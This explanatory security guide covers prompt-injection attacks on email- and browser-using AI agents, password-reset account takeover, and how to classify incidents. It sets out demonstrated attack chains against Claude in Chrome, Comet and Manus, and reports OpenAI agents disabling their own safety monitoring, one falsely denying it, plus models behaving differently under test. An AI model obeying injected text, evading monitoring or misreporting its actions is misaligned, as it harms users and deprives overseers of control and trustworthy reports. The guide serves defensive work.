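Zenity reported both demonstrations on 11 January 2026. OpenAI replied on 17 February, acknowledging "meaningful risks associated with prompt injection in agentic environments" and saying it was still working on resistance to them. Zenity says there is no patch, and argues that there can't be one because reading content and acting on it is the agent's whole job. SecurityWeek's *Zero-Click AI Browser Hacking* gives the same explanation. OpenAI doesn't say this in its quoted reply, so the claim should be credited to Zenity. The argument is only partly convincing. No patch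 can remove reading and acting from an agent, but a developer can forbid particular actions, as the purchase button shows, and Zenity itself recommends fixed limits of that kind.

Notebookcheck reported on 7 August that OpenAI would close Atlas on 9 August, but other products share its design. Zenity also tested Claude in Chrome, Anthropic's browser extension, by emailing hidden instructions to a user, who then asked for a summary of the latest emails. According to SecurityWeek, the attack copied the contents of the inbox to the attacker and could also share every file in the user's Google Drive with an outside account. Zenity reported its findings in December 2025 and January 2026, and Anthropic classified them as "informative". SecurityWeek described them as still unpatched at publication.

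Drive sharing deserves more attention than it usually gets. Unlike a leaked email, which exposes one message, a shared folder lets the attacker keep reading new files after the agent has finished, until someone checks the sharing settings and removes the attacker's access.

Some of the five companies whose products Zenity tested issued patches, according to Notebookcheck, while others declined and described the behaviour as intended. Perplexity blocked its Comet browser from reading files on the user's computer, but Zenity got past the fix twice. An owner can't assume that a published attack has stopped working, and should ask the vendor what it changed.

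### Manus and agents that run code

On 2 October, Fadilpašić (2026) reported in *This popular AI agent could be hacked by a single email* that Salt Labs researchers had found a way round the guardrails of Manus, a general-purpose agent.

Adversa AI's *Manus Agent Security Risks* lists Gmail, Google Drive and the payment service Stripe among the services that users can connect to the Manus agent. An email can start a task automatically. Each task runs on a separate cloud machine, where the agent has full control and unrestricted network access. Adversa is a security vendor with an interest in alarming its readers, but owners can check the functions it lists against the product's settings.

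Embrace The Red's *How Prompt Injection Exposes Manus' VS Code Server to the Internet* describes an earlier demonstration in which untrusted content led Manus to open a programming tool on its machine to the internet and send the attacker the address and password. Manus had a function for opening the machine to outsiders and could use it without human approval. Running an agent on a separate machine protects the owner's computer in such a case, but not a connected mailbox or payment account, because the agent can reach those from wherever it runs.

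### Pairing the firm's inputs with its actions

Once both inventories are complete, the owner can look for routes from a stranger's text to a harmful action. Zhao, Bhaskar and Dobriban (2026) took a similar approach in their LivePI test, which covers seven kinds of input, including emails, downloaded files and web pages, and five malicious goals, including the theft of protected information. The example firm has nine sources and eight actions, which makes 72 pairs. If its agent can't run code, the owner can rule out the nine pairs that depend on it.

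Many of the remaining 63 need only a glance. An email that makes the agent delete a newsletter is a nuisance, and the newsletter is still in the bin. The owner should concentrate on pairs that an attacker can start at any time and that the firm can't reverse. Theft usually takes more than one action, because the agent has to read something valuable before it can leak it, so it helps to write each route out in full. For this firm, the worst are probably these:

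1. **Email, old mail, reply to a stranger.** The agent searches the mailbox and sends what it finds to the attacker. This needs no browser. PromptArmor demonstrated a close relative with a sales agent built in OpenAI's Agent Builder, which emailed customers' data to an attacker after reading a hostile form submission.
2. **Email, old mail, web address.** The firm loses the same data, but the sent folder shows nothing. The owner would have to find the request in the browser's log.
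3. **Email or web page, message to clients.** The firm's clients receive a false invoice from the firm's real address. The firm can send a correction, but some clients may already have paid.
4. **Email, linked page, form on a logged-in site.** The agent changes a delivery address in the shop or a customer's details in the order system. The firm can correct the entry until goods or money move.
5. **Shared document or calendar invitation, file sharing.** A client with editing rights, or someone who has taken over that client's account, gets the agent to open a folder to outsiders. As with a forwarded invoice, the log entry may look normal.
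6. **Email, the agent's notes, a later payment.** The payment relies on false bank details that the agent noted days before. Someone who checks only the messages from the day of the payment will find nothing wrong with them.
7. **Email, password-reset message, another account.** The agent reads a reset link and passes it on, which can give the attacker an account that the browser was never logged in to.

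## Finding which accounts the agent's mailbox can unlock

To see how much the firm could lose through password-reset messages, the owner needs a list of every account that can be opened through the mailbox. The firm may well not have one, because the accounts build up over years as different people sign up for services. At the example firm, people used the same email address for 40 sign-ups.

### Why websites treat a mailbox as proof of identity

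A password reset usually goes like this:

1. Someone types an email address or username into the site's "forgot password" form. Anyone can do this, from anywhere.
2. The site generates a random value that works once and only for a short time. It emails this value, as a link or a code, to the address registered for the account.
3. Whoever opens the link or enters the code chooses a new password.

Emailed sign-in codes work in much the same way but don't change the password. Some sites accept the code instead of a password. Others require both, which is a form of two-factor authentication, where the visitor gives two separate proofs of identity. A magic link works like a code, except that the visitor clicks it instead of typing it in.

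A website can't see who is reading the mailbox. It checks only that the visitor has something it sent there, then treats that visitor as the legitimate user, as Wang, Arora and Reiter explain in *The 2FA Illusion*. The method is popular because it costs little and users have nothing extra to remember. It also lets websites leave a difficult job to the email provider. In *Email as a Master Key*, Li, Wang and Sun found that most of the large sites they examined rely on the provider to keep account recovery secure. They proposed that providers require a further check, such as a code sent by text message, before a reset email can be opened. That would also keep an agent from reading reset emails on its own.

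Email resets are safe only if nobody except the user reads the mailbox. *Web password recovery* (2018) describes two ways this can fail. Someone can forward the message to a third party, or malware on the user's device can obtain it. An AI agent creates a third way. The owner deliberately lets it read the mail, but it can act on a stranger's instructions, so the stranger may get the reset message.

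When connecting the agent, the owner will probably see a request for permission to read email. The request won't list the 40 accounts that the mailbox can unlock. Read-only access still leaves those accounts exposed, because the agent can read an emailed code and then type it into a website itself or send it to the attacker by any of the routes that leak other data.

A password reset is the easiest kind of takeover to notice, because the old password stops working. An attacker who signs in with an emailed code or a magic link doesn't have to change anything, so the only sign may be an alert about a new login. Wang and colleagues point out that if the site sends that alert to the same mailbox, an attacker who controls the mailbox can delete it.

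### Warnings from 2023 to 2026

Willison warned of this danger before many people had such agents. In April 2023, in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (2023), he gave the example of an instruction that makes an assistant search a mailbox for "password reset" and send the results to an attacker's server. A week later, in a talk published as *Prompt injection explained, with video, slides, and a transcript* (2023), he described an assistant that forwards the reset messages by email, then deletes the forwarded copies and the email that asked for them.

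Later that May, the security researcher Johann Rehberger demonstrated that a user's email could be stolen when ChatGPT, connected to plugins, visited a website. Joseph Thacker, who wrote an explanation of the demonstration, warned that reading someone's email can lead to the takeover of most of their other accounts. His example was also a password-reset message. He advised keeping tools that read the web separate from tools with sensitive access.

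In June 2025, Willison put the request to forward and delete reset messages in a short, friendly email addressed to "Simon's assistant". The email contained no code or hidden text, and anyone could have written it.

Two months later, researchers at Brave, which makes a competing browser, demonstrated an attack on a real product, Perplexity's Comet browser. Chaikin and Sahib describe it in *Agentic Browser Security*. A user asked Comet to summarise a Reddit page, and a hidden comment on the page took over the task. Comet looked up the user's email address, requested a sign-in code for the user's Perplexity account, read the code in a logged-in Gmail tab and posted both the address and the code in a reply on Reddit. Anyone who saw the reply in time could have taken over the account.

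Brave reported the flaw on 25 July 2025. Perplexity's first fix, two days later, was incomplete. By 13 August the flaw appeared to be fixed. But after publishing the details on 20 August, Chaikin and Sahib added that further tests had shown Perplexity still hadn't fully dealt with this kind of attack.

In *Agentic Email* (17 February 2026), the software writer Martin Fowler reported that people, including some "very senior and powerful people", were now giving agents this kind of access. He called email "the nerve center of my life" and thought the risk was worse because so many password resets go through it. Fowler had not heard of any major breach caused by an email agent and allowed that he might be alarmist, but he thought the lack of breaches might not last.

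One person Fowler spoke to runs an agent that can read email but has no internet connection. It writes draft replies to a plain text file for a person to review. Such an agent could still read a reset code, but it couldn't send the code anywhere itself. Fowler accepts that an agent limited this way would be much less useful.

### How one email opened Slack, X and Claude accounts

Zenity Labs' *Claude in Chrome*, published on 5 August 2026, shows that the attack used to copy a user's inbox through Anthropic's browser extension also led to account takeovers. The hostile email looked like an invitation to coffee. The user only had to ask Claude for a summary of the latest emails, without opening the message or clicking on anything in it.

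The injection gave the researchers access to the inbox, including messages that arrived afterwards. They used this to take over three accounts:

- **Slack.** They started a sign-in with the user's address, and Slack emailed a confirmation code. The code reached them through the hijacked browser, and they got in with access to the user's whole message history.
- **X.** They requested a password reset, obtained the emailed code in the same way and completed the reset.
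- **Claude.ai.** They requested a magic link and used it to sign in. This gave them the user's past chats and uploaded files, along with any services the user had connected to Claude.

For Slack and X, whether the user's browser was logged in to the account didn't matter, because the attacker needed only the emailed code. An owner who logs the agent's browser out of every sensitive site but leaves the mailbox open is still exposed to this attack.

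Zenity Labs reports that the initial injection worked both when the extension was set to act without asking and when it was set to ask first. The demonstration shows what a successful attack can do, but Zenity doesn't say how many attempts it took, so we don't know how often an attacker would succeed. Zenity also has a commercial interest in the finding. CTech's *Israeli researchers uncover zero-click attacks targeting AI browsers* reports that the company announced $125 million in new funding in the same week. There is no report of criminals using the attack.

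According to the timeline in Zenity Labs' post, the "informative" label applied to the first of two reports, which covered the injection. Zenity sent that report on 27 December 2025 through HackerOne, a service that handles reports of security flaws, and the report received the label on 27 January 2026. HackerOne generally uses this label for reports that contain useful information but don't need an immediate fix.

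A second report, sent on 12 January, covered the account takeovers. HackerOne closed it the next day as a duplicate of the first, and on 27 January Anthropic ruled it ineligible for its disclosure programme. Zenity Labs gives no reason for either decision. When it published its findings in August, more than seven months after the first report, it said that the risks and vulnerabilities remained.

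Anthropic has strengthened the extension's defenses since the pilot. Its announcement *Claude in Chrome is generally available*, undated but online in August 2026, describes further training against known attacks and software that screens emails and web pages for injections. Another check compares each action with the user's request and blocks any that don't match. In Anthropic's tests with these safeguards on, no attack succeeded against Claude Opus 5, and 0.3% succeeded against Claude Fable 5.

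A check of this kind could well stop Zenity's attack, since a request to summarise email gives no reason to sign in to Slack. But the announcement doesn't mention Zenity, and Anthropic has not said there or on its help page that it fixed this attack. An owner who depends on the extension should ask Anthropic whether it has.

Anthropic's help page *Use Claude in Chrome safely* says the risk of prompt injection "is not zero". It recommends a separate browser profile without access to sensitive accounts, and strongly advises against using the extension with work accounts that hold sensitive company data. The example firm's mailbox is such an account. A separate profile that includes the mailbox still gives access to the accounts the mailbox can unlock.

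Anthropic also offers a connection to the password manager 1Password, which fills in passwords and one-time codes without showing them to Claude. This doesn't protect codes that arrive by email, which enter the agent's prompt if it reads the mailbox.

### Mapping the firm's 40 accounts

The owner can find most of the accounts by checking the firm's password manager and searching the mailbox for welcome messages. A hijacked agent could run the same search, so the firm shouldn't count on an attacker not knowing where it has accounts.

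For each account, the owner logs out, clicks "forgot password" in a private browser window and completes the reset, noting what the site requires. Wang and colleagues did this by hand at 50 major websites, and repeated the test with two-factor authentication turned on where a site offered it. Reading a site's help page is quicker, but earlier research that Wang's team cites found such pages unreliable on recovery. At ten minutes per account, the firm's 40 accounts would take just under seven hours.

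Suppose the owner finds the following:

| Protection | Accounts | What an attacker needs | Is the mailbox enough? |
|---|---:|---|---|
| Password, with a reset by email | 25 | The reset message | Yes |
| Password and an emailed code, with a reset by email | 10 | The reset message and the code, both in the same mailbox | Yes |
| Password and a hardware key, a small device that the user plugs in or taps | 5 | The device, or a way round it | No |

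The mailbox can therefore unlock 35 of the 40 accounts. The ten with an emailed code deserve particular attention because whoever turned on the code probably believes it protects those accounts.

Wang and colleagues use a simple piece of logic to find such cases. Let X stand for access to the account, P for the password and E for the ability to read the registered mailbox. The arrow means that what is on the right is enough to get what is on the left, and ∧ means "and". The login page asks for a password and an emailed code:

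X ⇐ P ∧ E

The reset page gives a new password to anyone who can read the mailbox:

P ⇐ E

Replacing P in the first line with E gives X ⇐ E ∧ E, which simplifies to X ⇐ E. The site requires two proofs, but access to the mailbox is enough to provide both. If the second proof were a hardware key, H, the same substitution would give X ⇐ E ∧ H, and the attacker would still need the key.

The firm's numbers are invented, but they are close to what researchers have found. Wang and colleagues tested 50 sites from August to October 2024, and 49 let users sign in with a single proof of identity. Only eight of those 49 offered sign-in by email alone, but when the researchers included password resets, access to the mailbox was enough at 44 of the 49, or 89.8%.

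Two-factor authentication made a large difference. With it turned on, the mailbox alone was enough to get into an account at six of the 33 sites that offered it (18.2%). Email alone could still reset the password at 18 of the 33, so at 12 sites only the second factor kept a mailbox thief out of the account.

The true figure may be higher than 18.2%, because Wang and colleagues didn't try customer support. They cite an earlier experiment in which Amft and colleagues simulated lockouts from 71 accounts and recovered 52.1% of them with only the registered email address. A site can demand a hardware key at login and then waive it for someone who writes in saying they lost it. So the owner should find out what each of the five protected services does when a customer loses the key. Rao (2025) writes in *Lost and Found* that sign-in has moved to fingerprints and passkeys (cryptographic keys that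 replace passwords), while recovery still relies on email and text messages.

Financial services may be better protected. Li and colleagues' older study of 239 busy websites found that attackers with access to only the mailbox could take over accounts at 81.1% of the sites, but none of the six financial sites allowed recovery by email alone. Six is a small sample, and the study couldn't test most online banks because they don't let outsiders open an account. The firm's owner should test the bank's recovery process like any other.

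Another 11.4% of the sites in that study used email for resets, but an attacker who had only the mailbox couldn't get into accounts there. Some required a username that the attacker didn't know, and others blocked logins that looked unusual. Both obstacles are weaker against a hijacked agent, because old mail often contains the username and a login from the firm's own browser may not look unusual.

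Some of the 35 accounts need more protection than others. Losing the login for a trade magazine would hardly matter, but someone with access to the payroll account could redirect salaries. The map should therefore record what each account allows, such as paying money, reading client data or posting in the firm's name.

### When one account opens another

The count of 35 covers only the accounts that the mailbox unlocks directly. To find the rest, the owner assumes an attacker controls these 35 and checks which other accounts each one could unlock. The owner adds any new accounts to the list and repeats the check on them until no more turn up.

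Suppose one of the 35 is the firm's document drive, and someone saved a file of backup codes there. Many sites issue them when a user turns on two-factor authentication, in case the user loses the device. If the file covers two of the five accounts with hardware keys, the attacker can reset those passwords by email and use a backup code in place of the key, which brings the total to 37. Wang and colleagues give a similar warning about keeping backup codes and passwords in the same place.

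Other accounts can open many more at once:

- An account with Google or Facebook may let its holder sign in elsewhere without a separate password. In Li and colleagues' study, 136 of the 239 sites accepted at least one such outside login.
- A password manager may hold the login for nearly everything. CTech reports that Zenity compromised a user's password manager account through a calendar invitation that Perplexity's Comet read.
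- An AI assistant may have its own connections. The Claude.ai account in Zenity's demonstration could open any Google Drive, Gmail or calendar that its user had linked to it.
- The account with the company that registered the firm's domain name controls where the firm's email goes. An attacker who gets into it could redirect mail for every employee, including people whose mailboxes the agent never had access to.

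The domain account is probably the worst of these for the example firm, because each employee's address is likely to be the recovery address for other accounts, none of which are among the 40. The owner can't map all of those accounts in an afternoon, but can at least check whether the domain account can be reset through the agent's mailbox. If it can, it belongs at the top of the list.

### Why changing the mailbox password may not end the damage

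An owner who discovers a break-in will probably change the mailbox password first. That is the right response to a stolen password, but a prompt injection doesn't need one, because the agent already has permission to read the mail. Once the owner reconnects the agent with the new password, the attack can start again if the hostile email is still in the mailbox or the agent copied its instructions into its notes.

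The new password also doesn't affect accounts the attacker has already entered. Each has its own password and logged-in sessions, and the attacker may have changed its recovery address. Even changing a captured account's password may not lock the attacker out, because some sites leave existing sessions open until the user ends them separately. Rao shows a recovery process in which the website ends them itself.

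Zorz (2026) reports in *Anthropic locks out Claude users after infostealers hijack login sessions* that attackers got into Claude accounts in August 2026 using only sessions stolen by infostealers, malware that collects login data from infected computers. The attackers did not use prompt injection, but a stolen session gives the same access however the attacker obtained it.

Some kinds of access don't depend on the victim's login. Zenity Labs notes that the Google Drive sharing in its demonstration survives password changes, ended sessions and two-factor authentication resets, because the attacker reads the files from a different account.

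If the agent set up a forwarding rule in the mail settings, the mail provider will keep sending copies to the attacker after the password changes. Connected apps may also have their own permission to read the mailbox, and whether a new password cancels it depends on the provider.

The order of the clean-up therefore matters. If the owner starts by resetting the passwords on all 35 accounts while a forwarding rule is still active, each site emails a new reset link to the firm and the attacker receives a copy.

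## Telling prompt injection apart from missing checks, software flaws and the agent's own errors

People have used "prompt injection" for two kinds of incident, and the owner needs to know which one happened before deciding whether to turn the agent back on. In the first, a hostile email takes control of the agent, and another email could do the same again. In the second, a website sends a password-reset link to a stranger who asked for it. The firm's agent may have played no part in that break-in, in which case switching it off would not prevent another.

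### Four questions about an incident

| Question | How to find out | What to repair |
|---|---|---|
| Did untrusted text change the agent's goal? | Repeat the task in a test account without the suspect text, and see whether the agent still does the same thing | The agent's access, because better training only lowers the odds |
| Did ordinary code fail to check authority? | Imagine a plain web form in place of the model, and ask whether the same request would have succeeded | The code that carries out the action |
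| Was the software around the agent broken? | Trace how the command reached the model, and see whether the same thing happens with a different model | The browser, extension or other program |
| Did the agent overstep with no attacker present? | Search everything in the prompt for an outsider's text that could explain the action | The agent's instructions and permissions |

An incident can have several causes, so the owner should answer all four questions. The owner needs a log of the full prompt, because the text that influenced the agent may be invisible in the mail program or may come from the agent's notes. The owner should also repeat any test several times, because a model can respond differently to the same prompt and may fail only on some runs.

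### How attackers took over Instagram accounts through Meta's assistant

In March 2026, Meta announced an AI support assistant for all Facebook and Instagram accounts that could reset passwords, according to 404 Media's *Hackers Simply Asked Meta AI to Give Them Access*. Help Net Security's *Hackers used Meta’s AI support system to hijack over 20,000 Instagram accounts* quotes Meta as saying at the time that it was "rigorously testing" its AI systems.

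The assistant was meant to help people who had lost access to their accounts. Attackers named someone else's account and gave their own email address. The system sent that address the means to reset the password, and the attackers chose a new one.

The Office of the Maine Attorney General's *Data Breach Notices* (2026) dates the breach to 17 April 2026 and its discovery to 31 May. It may have begun earlier, since MacRumors (2026) cites 404 Media's report that hackers had known of the method since March. Krebs on Security (2026) reported that by the last weekend of May, instructions were circulating on Telegram and attackers had posted pro-Iranian images on the accounts of the Obama White House and a senior Space Force official. Attackers also took short usernames, which allegedly had a resale value of more than half a million dollars. Some victims told 404 Media that they had no way to reach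 a human at Meta.

The Maine notice lists 20,225 people as affected. That figure is an upper bound, although some news reports wrote "at least 20,225". According to SecurityWeek, Meta counted users without two-factor authentication whose passwords had been reset through the tool and whose accounts an attacker had probably entered. Some of them may have used the tool to get back into their own accounts.

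Internal Meta documents give a wider count, according to *In AI blunder, more than 34,000 Instagram accounts were attacked* (Isaac and Tan, 2026). The attacks affected roughly 34,000 accounts, of which attackers breached 20,000 and changed the usernames of more than 3,500. Two-factor authentication may have protected some of the accounts that weren't breached, although Isaac and Tan don't say so.

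Meta's *Incident Notification* (2026), a letter to Nebraska's attorney general, says that attackers could log in after a reset only if the account holder had not turned on two-factor authentication. The hackers who released a video of the method also said it failed on protected accounts, according to Krebs on Security. Early press reports were less clear. Engadget's *Meta's AI support chatbot made it ridiculously easy for hackers* reported that attackers could request resets even for protected accounts. This is compatible with Meta's letter, because logging in to a protected account requires a code from the owner's phone as well as the new password. MacRumors reported that the assistant appeared to have bypassed two-factor authentication in some cases, which Meta's letter contradicts. Some of the confusion may come from the verification code that the assistant emailed to attackers, which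 resembles a second factor but proved only that they could read the address they had just supplied.

The attackers didn't need access to the victim's mailbox. If the example firm had an Instagram account without two-factor authentication, a stranger could have taken it over even if the firm had no agent and its email was secure. The firm can turn on two-factor authentication, though only Meta can fix its own code.

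### Did the attackers trick the model, or was a check missing?

Much of the press described the incident as hackers fooling a chatbot. *Meta confirms thousands of Instagram accounts were hacked*, published by this week in security, reported that hackers "repeatedly tricked" the chatbot. The Decoder called the incident a prompt injection at its core, because the model couldn't reliably distinguish the attackers' requests from honest ones. Ian Goldin, a threat researcher at the telecoms company Lumen, told Krebs on Security that AI bots can be persuaded and tricked, just as human support staff can.

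Meta gave regulators a different explanation. In the Nebraska letter, dated 5 June, it wrote that the tool "worked properly and functioned as intended". It attributed the fault to "a separate code path", where the system failed to check whether the email address the visitor gave matched the one on the account. In a statement to the press, Meta's spokesperson Andy Stone also blamed back-end checks and said "it wasn't due to the AI agent itself".

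The web-form comparison supports Meta's position. If Meta's description is accurate, a plain form with boxes for a username and an email address would have sent out the same links. The assistant also kept its original goal of helping locked-out people recover their accounts, but it helped people who lied about who they were. Willison (2026) thought the attack hardly qualified as prompt injection, and advised against giving a support bot the power to hand over an account in one step.

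If "prompt injection" means any case where strangers' text makes an assistant do something its operator didn't want, the term covers what happened with Meta's assistant. But it also covers every successful lie to a chatbot, so it no longer helps anyone find the fault.

Meta has reasons to prefer its own version, because engineers can fix a missing check quickly, whereas an assistant that anyone can manipulate would raise doubts about the customer-service agents Meta had just begun offering to businesses. Meta also doesn't say in its letter whether the assistant had instructions to compare the two addresses. If it did, the model failed as well as the code. The phrase "functioned as intended" covers only the tool, which Meta itself connected to a code path without the check. Even The Decoder, which blames prompt injection, notes that the path the AI could call lacked a firm safeguard. A missing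 check is therefore the best-supported cause, though perhaps not the only one.

### Why code has to decide who may reset a password

The press accounts and Meta explain the attack differently, but both explanations imply that ordinary code, rather than the model, must decide who may reset a password. If the press accounts are right, the attackers persuaded the model. Meta could train it to refuse that approach, but *Hacking Meta's AI Chatbot* (Schneier, 2026) argues that there are many others and that "they cannot be blocked as a class". The decision therefore has to rest with code, which doesn't respond to persuasion. If Meta is right, the code failed to compare two addresses, and the repair is to make it compare them.

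The assistant's reset function would accept only a username. The code would look up the registered address and send the link there, without showing it to the model. A commenter on Schneier's post suggested both precautions. With them in place, an attacker who completely fooled the assistant could do little more than trigger an unwanted email.

Schneier concludes that chatbots aren't trustworthy enough for this work. He is right about a chatbot that decides who owns an account, but his conclusion is less convincing for one that explains the process and passes requests to code that can refuse them.

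The rule causes problems for people who have genuinely lost the registered mailbox. The Decoder suggests sending a notification to a device the user has already verified, but some users won't have one. A strict check would lock them out or leave them waiting for a human. Meta told Isaac and Tan that its automated support had helped raise the number of users in the United States and Canada who recovered hacked accounts by 30% last year, so locking these users out would be a real loss.

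A check in code can also fail if it relies on weak evidence. MacRumors reported that Meta appeared to treat a visitor's location as a sign of ownership, and that attackers had used AI to get past requests for a selfie. A program that carried out either check without error would still have let the wrong people in.

Meta plans to compare the email address with the one on file. Even that wouldn't protect the example firm from its own agent, because the agent reads the mailbox at that address. The code has to require something the agent doesn't have.

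### When other software gives the agent orders

Claude in Chrome is a browser extension, and the security company LayerX found that other extensions could command it. According to CyberScoop's *Flaw in Claude’s Chrome extension*, it accepted commands from any script running on Claude's website without checking whose script it was. LayerX used this flaw to share Google Drive files with outsiders, monitor recent email and send messages in the user's name. LayerX reported the flaw on 27 April 2026. Anthropic's fix of 6 May required approval for more actions, but LayerX's researcher Aviad Gispan could still take control in some situations.

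Anthropic also limited outside commands to nine fixed tasks, three of which read the user's Gmail, latest Google document and calendar. Manifold Security found that a rogue extension could still start these three. Malwarebytes' *Claude for Chrome flaw could let rogue extensions access your Gmail* (2026) points out that the fix restricted the requests but did not verify who was making them. By default, the user still had to approve the task, but with the "Act without asking" setting on, it ran silently. An agent that works overnight depends on a setting of that kind. The Hacker News (2026) inspected the current version and found no patch as of 14 July.

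Manifold classed its finding as indirect prompt injection, and LayerX called the flaw it found a confused-deputy problem. The Hacker News placed Manifold's bug in the extension, because the attack worked with all three Claude models the extension offered. That is the better classification, because the forged command reached the model through the channel reserved for its user. Even a model that never obeyed instructions in a stranger's email would have obeyed it. A vendor's figures on resistance to prompt injection therefore don't measure an agent's exposure to this type of flaw.

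Companies other than Anthropic are also affected. The Hacker News' *One Extension Could Hijack AI Assistants* (2026) reports that researchers used a single extension to hijack AI features in five products, including Google Chrome and Microsoft Edge. In *Security Check-in Quick Hits* (2026), the blogger Rod Trent distinguishes this technique from classic prompt injection, because the extension supplied the assistant's complete instructions. Google and Microsoft have issued patches. The Chrome flaw has the same reference number as one that Unit 42 described and Google fixed in early January, so the two reports should be counted as one flaw.

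All of these attacks need a malicious extension on the user's machine. The example firm can remove most of the danger by giving the agent a browser with no other extensions, which costs almost nothing.

### When the agent oversteps without an attacker

An agent can also exceed its instructions when nobody is attacking it. OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving by 16 October 2026, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026). On 20 October, the company described two recent cases in which agents had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken its safety monitoring, according to ABC News's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026). OpenAI suggested this could be "benign" over-persistence but had no satisfying explanation.

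One of the two agents falsely denied what it had done. An owner investigating an incident should therefore rely on the log of tool calls rather than the agent's own account of them.

Other cases are harder to classify. Tangermann (2026), in *Meta’s AI Support Bot Is Giving Hackers Access*, mentions a March report that an in-house agent at Meta had exposed sensitive user data to unauthorised people. Tangermann mentions no attacker. But if the agent could show them the data, an access check may also have been missing.

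When the agent at the example firm oversteps, the result could look much like a break-in. Suppose the owner asks the agent to download an invoice from a supplier's website, and the saved password no longer works. The agent requests a reset, reads the link in the mailbox, sets a new password and writes it in its notes. The next morning a colleague can't log in, and the firm finds the new password in a plain text file. Nobody attacked the firm. The agent used its mailbox access to finish the task, and its instructions didn't rule that out.

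To tell an overstep from a hijacking, the owner can look at the step just before the reset. If the reset followed a failed login and no outsider's text mentions the account, an overstep is more likely. The owner should also check the supplier's page, since a false notice there telling visitors to reset their passwords would make this a prompt injection.

### Is prompt injection the core risk?

OWASP, a non-profit that publishes lists of common software risks, ranks prompt injection as the top risk for applications built on language models. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, cites this ranking and treats indirect injection as the kind that matters for browser agents.

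There are good reasons to put prompt injection first, at least for an agent that reads mail. An attacker needs only the agent's address, whereas the extension attacks need a foothold on the user's machine and the Instagram attack needed a mistake in Meta's code. Prompt injection is also harder to fix. Meta can add code that compares two addresses, and Manifold's researchers thought one line of code would stop the forged requests they had found, but no comparable fix exists for prompt injection. It can also work when the surrounding software behaves as designed, as in Zenity's account takeovers, where the websites sent their codes to the correct address.

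The evidence of actual harm points the other way. The Instagram attackers may have entered up to 20,225 accounts, while Darktrace knew of only a handful of confirmed victims of injection by email. This comparison is somewhat unfair, because Instagram has an enormous number of users and Meta had to notify regulators. The figures show that a missing check can do harm on a large scale, but they don't show which danger is greater for a firm whose agent reads strangers' mail every night. The comparison also depends on how prompt injection is defined. The Decoder calls the Instagram attack a prompt injection, and under that definition the 20,225 accounts would support the claim instead of counting against it.

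A more serious objection is that many of these incidents would still have happened with a perfect defense against prompt injection. Such a defense wouldn't have made Meta's code compare addresses, stopped one extension from commanding another or kept OpenAI's agents from disabling their monitoring. The Cloud Security Alliance itself lists six categories of risk that developers should model separately.

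Constantin (2026) argues the opposite in *AI agent security*, that four attacks published within about ten days in July share a single flaw. They include Manifold's attack on Claude's extension and one that poisoned an agent's memory. Both result in an agent with real powers serving the wrong person. But checking who is making a request would stop only the first, because the second relies on false text already in the agent's memory. An owner who treated them as one flaw might fix the extension but not the agent's notes file.

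Mislabeling an incident can also excuse the people responsible for it. Calling Meta's missing check prompt injection makes an avoidable mistake look like an unavoidable property of AI. A vendor that treats every incident as an ordinary bug may patch one path and leave the model with more power than it should have.

For the example firm, prompt injection is probably the easiest way for an outsider to take control of the agent. It often combines with missing checks, software flaws or the agent's own errors, and these largely determine how much the outsider gains. In LayerX's demonstration, a software flaw let the researchers send commands, and they then altered the page to hide the labels on sensitive information from the agent. In Zenity's, the injection gave the attackers a reset code, which was useful only because X accepted it as sufficient proof of identity.

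When an attack needs two failures, preventing either one stops it, and the injection is usually harder to prevent. If the site doesn't waive it, a hardware key requirement on an account stops a stranger who has talked a support assistant into a reset, a hijacked agent that has read the reset email, and an agent that resets the password on its own initiative. It doesn't stop a rogue extension from using an account that the agent's browser is already logged in to.

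## Estimating how often an injection succeeds

The chance that an agent is hijacked depends on how many attacks arrive and how often one works. AI companies publish figures only for how often an attack works, and these vary widely. Anthropic has published attack success rates of 0%, 2% and 91% for the same model, Claude Opus 5. All three can be correct, because the tests had different attackers, safeguards and tasks.

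### How to read a success rate

When AI companies release a model, many also publish a long report on its tests, called a system card. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, dated 1 September, is detailed enough to show what an owner should look for.

Some success rates are for the model alone, and others are for a whole product. In Anthropic's browser test, 2.64% of attempts against Fable 5.1 succeeded when the model ran without added safeguards. None succeeded in auto mode, where other software screens what the model reads and blocks suspicious actions. The firm can expect the lower rate only if its product has those safeguards switched on.

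The product may also use a different model from the one in its name. When a filter flags a request as possibly involving hacking or biology, Fable 5.1 sends it to an older Claude model. In the browser test, older models were used in about 16% of attempts, but those attempts accounted for 21 of the 29 successful attacks.

The success rate depends even more on the attacker. Some tests replay a fixed set of attacks, while others use an adaptive attacker. For its coding tests, Anthropic uses Shade, an automated adaptive attacker built by the security company Gray Swan. With an older version of Shade, 2.68% of attempts against Opus 5 succeeded. After Gray Swan trained Shade for longer and on more varied attacks, the rate rose to 90.93%. Opus 5 had done better than Fable 5.1 against the older version, but it did worse than Fable 5.1 against the new one.

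Anthropic regards the new Shade as a stress test rather than a forecast, because Shade trained on the same 40 scenarios it was tested on and had 200 attempts at each. Real attackers don't know the firm's exact set-up, although they can buy the same product and practise on it. Other adaptive attackers are less inventive, such as the one Anthropic used for an earlier browser test, which tried and combined techniques already known to work.

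The success rate also depends on whether it counts attempts or scenarios. The browser test allowed ten attempts at each of 110 scenarios. Of these 1,100 attempts, 29 succeeded (2.64%). At least one attempt succeeded in ten of the 110 scenarios (9.1%). The share of scenarios is more useful to an owner who wants to know whether a persistent attacker will eventually get in.

Finally, the test should resemble the work the owner's agent does. VentureBeat, a technology news site, reported that attacks on Claude Opus 4.6 failed every time in a coding test. When the same model operated a computer through its screen, mouse and keyboard, 78.6% of attacks had succeeded by the 200th attempt. In Anthropic's adaptive tests of Fable 5.1, however, attacks succeeded more often in coding. So an owner can't assume that one kind of work is always safer. The LivePI test by Zhao and colleagues, which includes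 hostile emails, is closer to the work of the firm's agent than any coding test.

Test results may also differ from real use because the model notices that it is in a test. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that 43% of audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, the same underlying model as Fable 5.2, showed signs that the model had treated the situation as a test and let this affect a choice. The audits looked for misbehaviour in general, not for prompt injection, and cheema complains that Anthropic hardly estimates how this awareness changes behaviour. If a model is more careful when it suspects a test, injection tests will understate the risk in a real mailbox.

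### Recent figures for Claude models

These are Anthropic's September results for Opus 5 and Fable 5.1, both with thinking on, meaning the model reasons step by step before it acts. "Safeguards" here means protections aimed specifically at prompt injection.

| Test | What the rate counts | Safeguards | Opus 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---:|---:|
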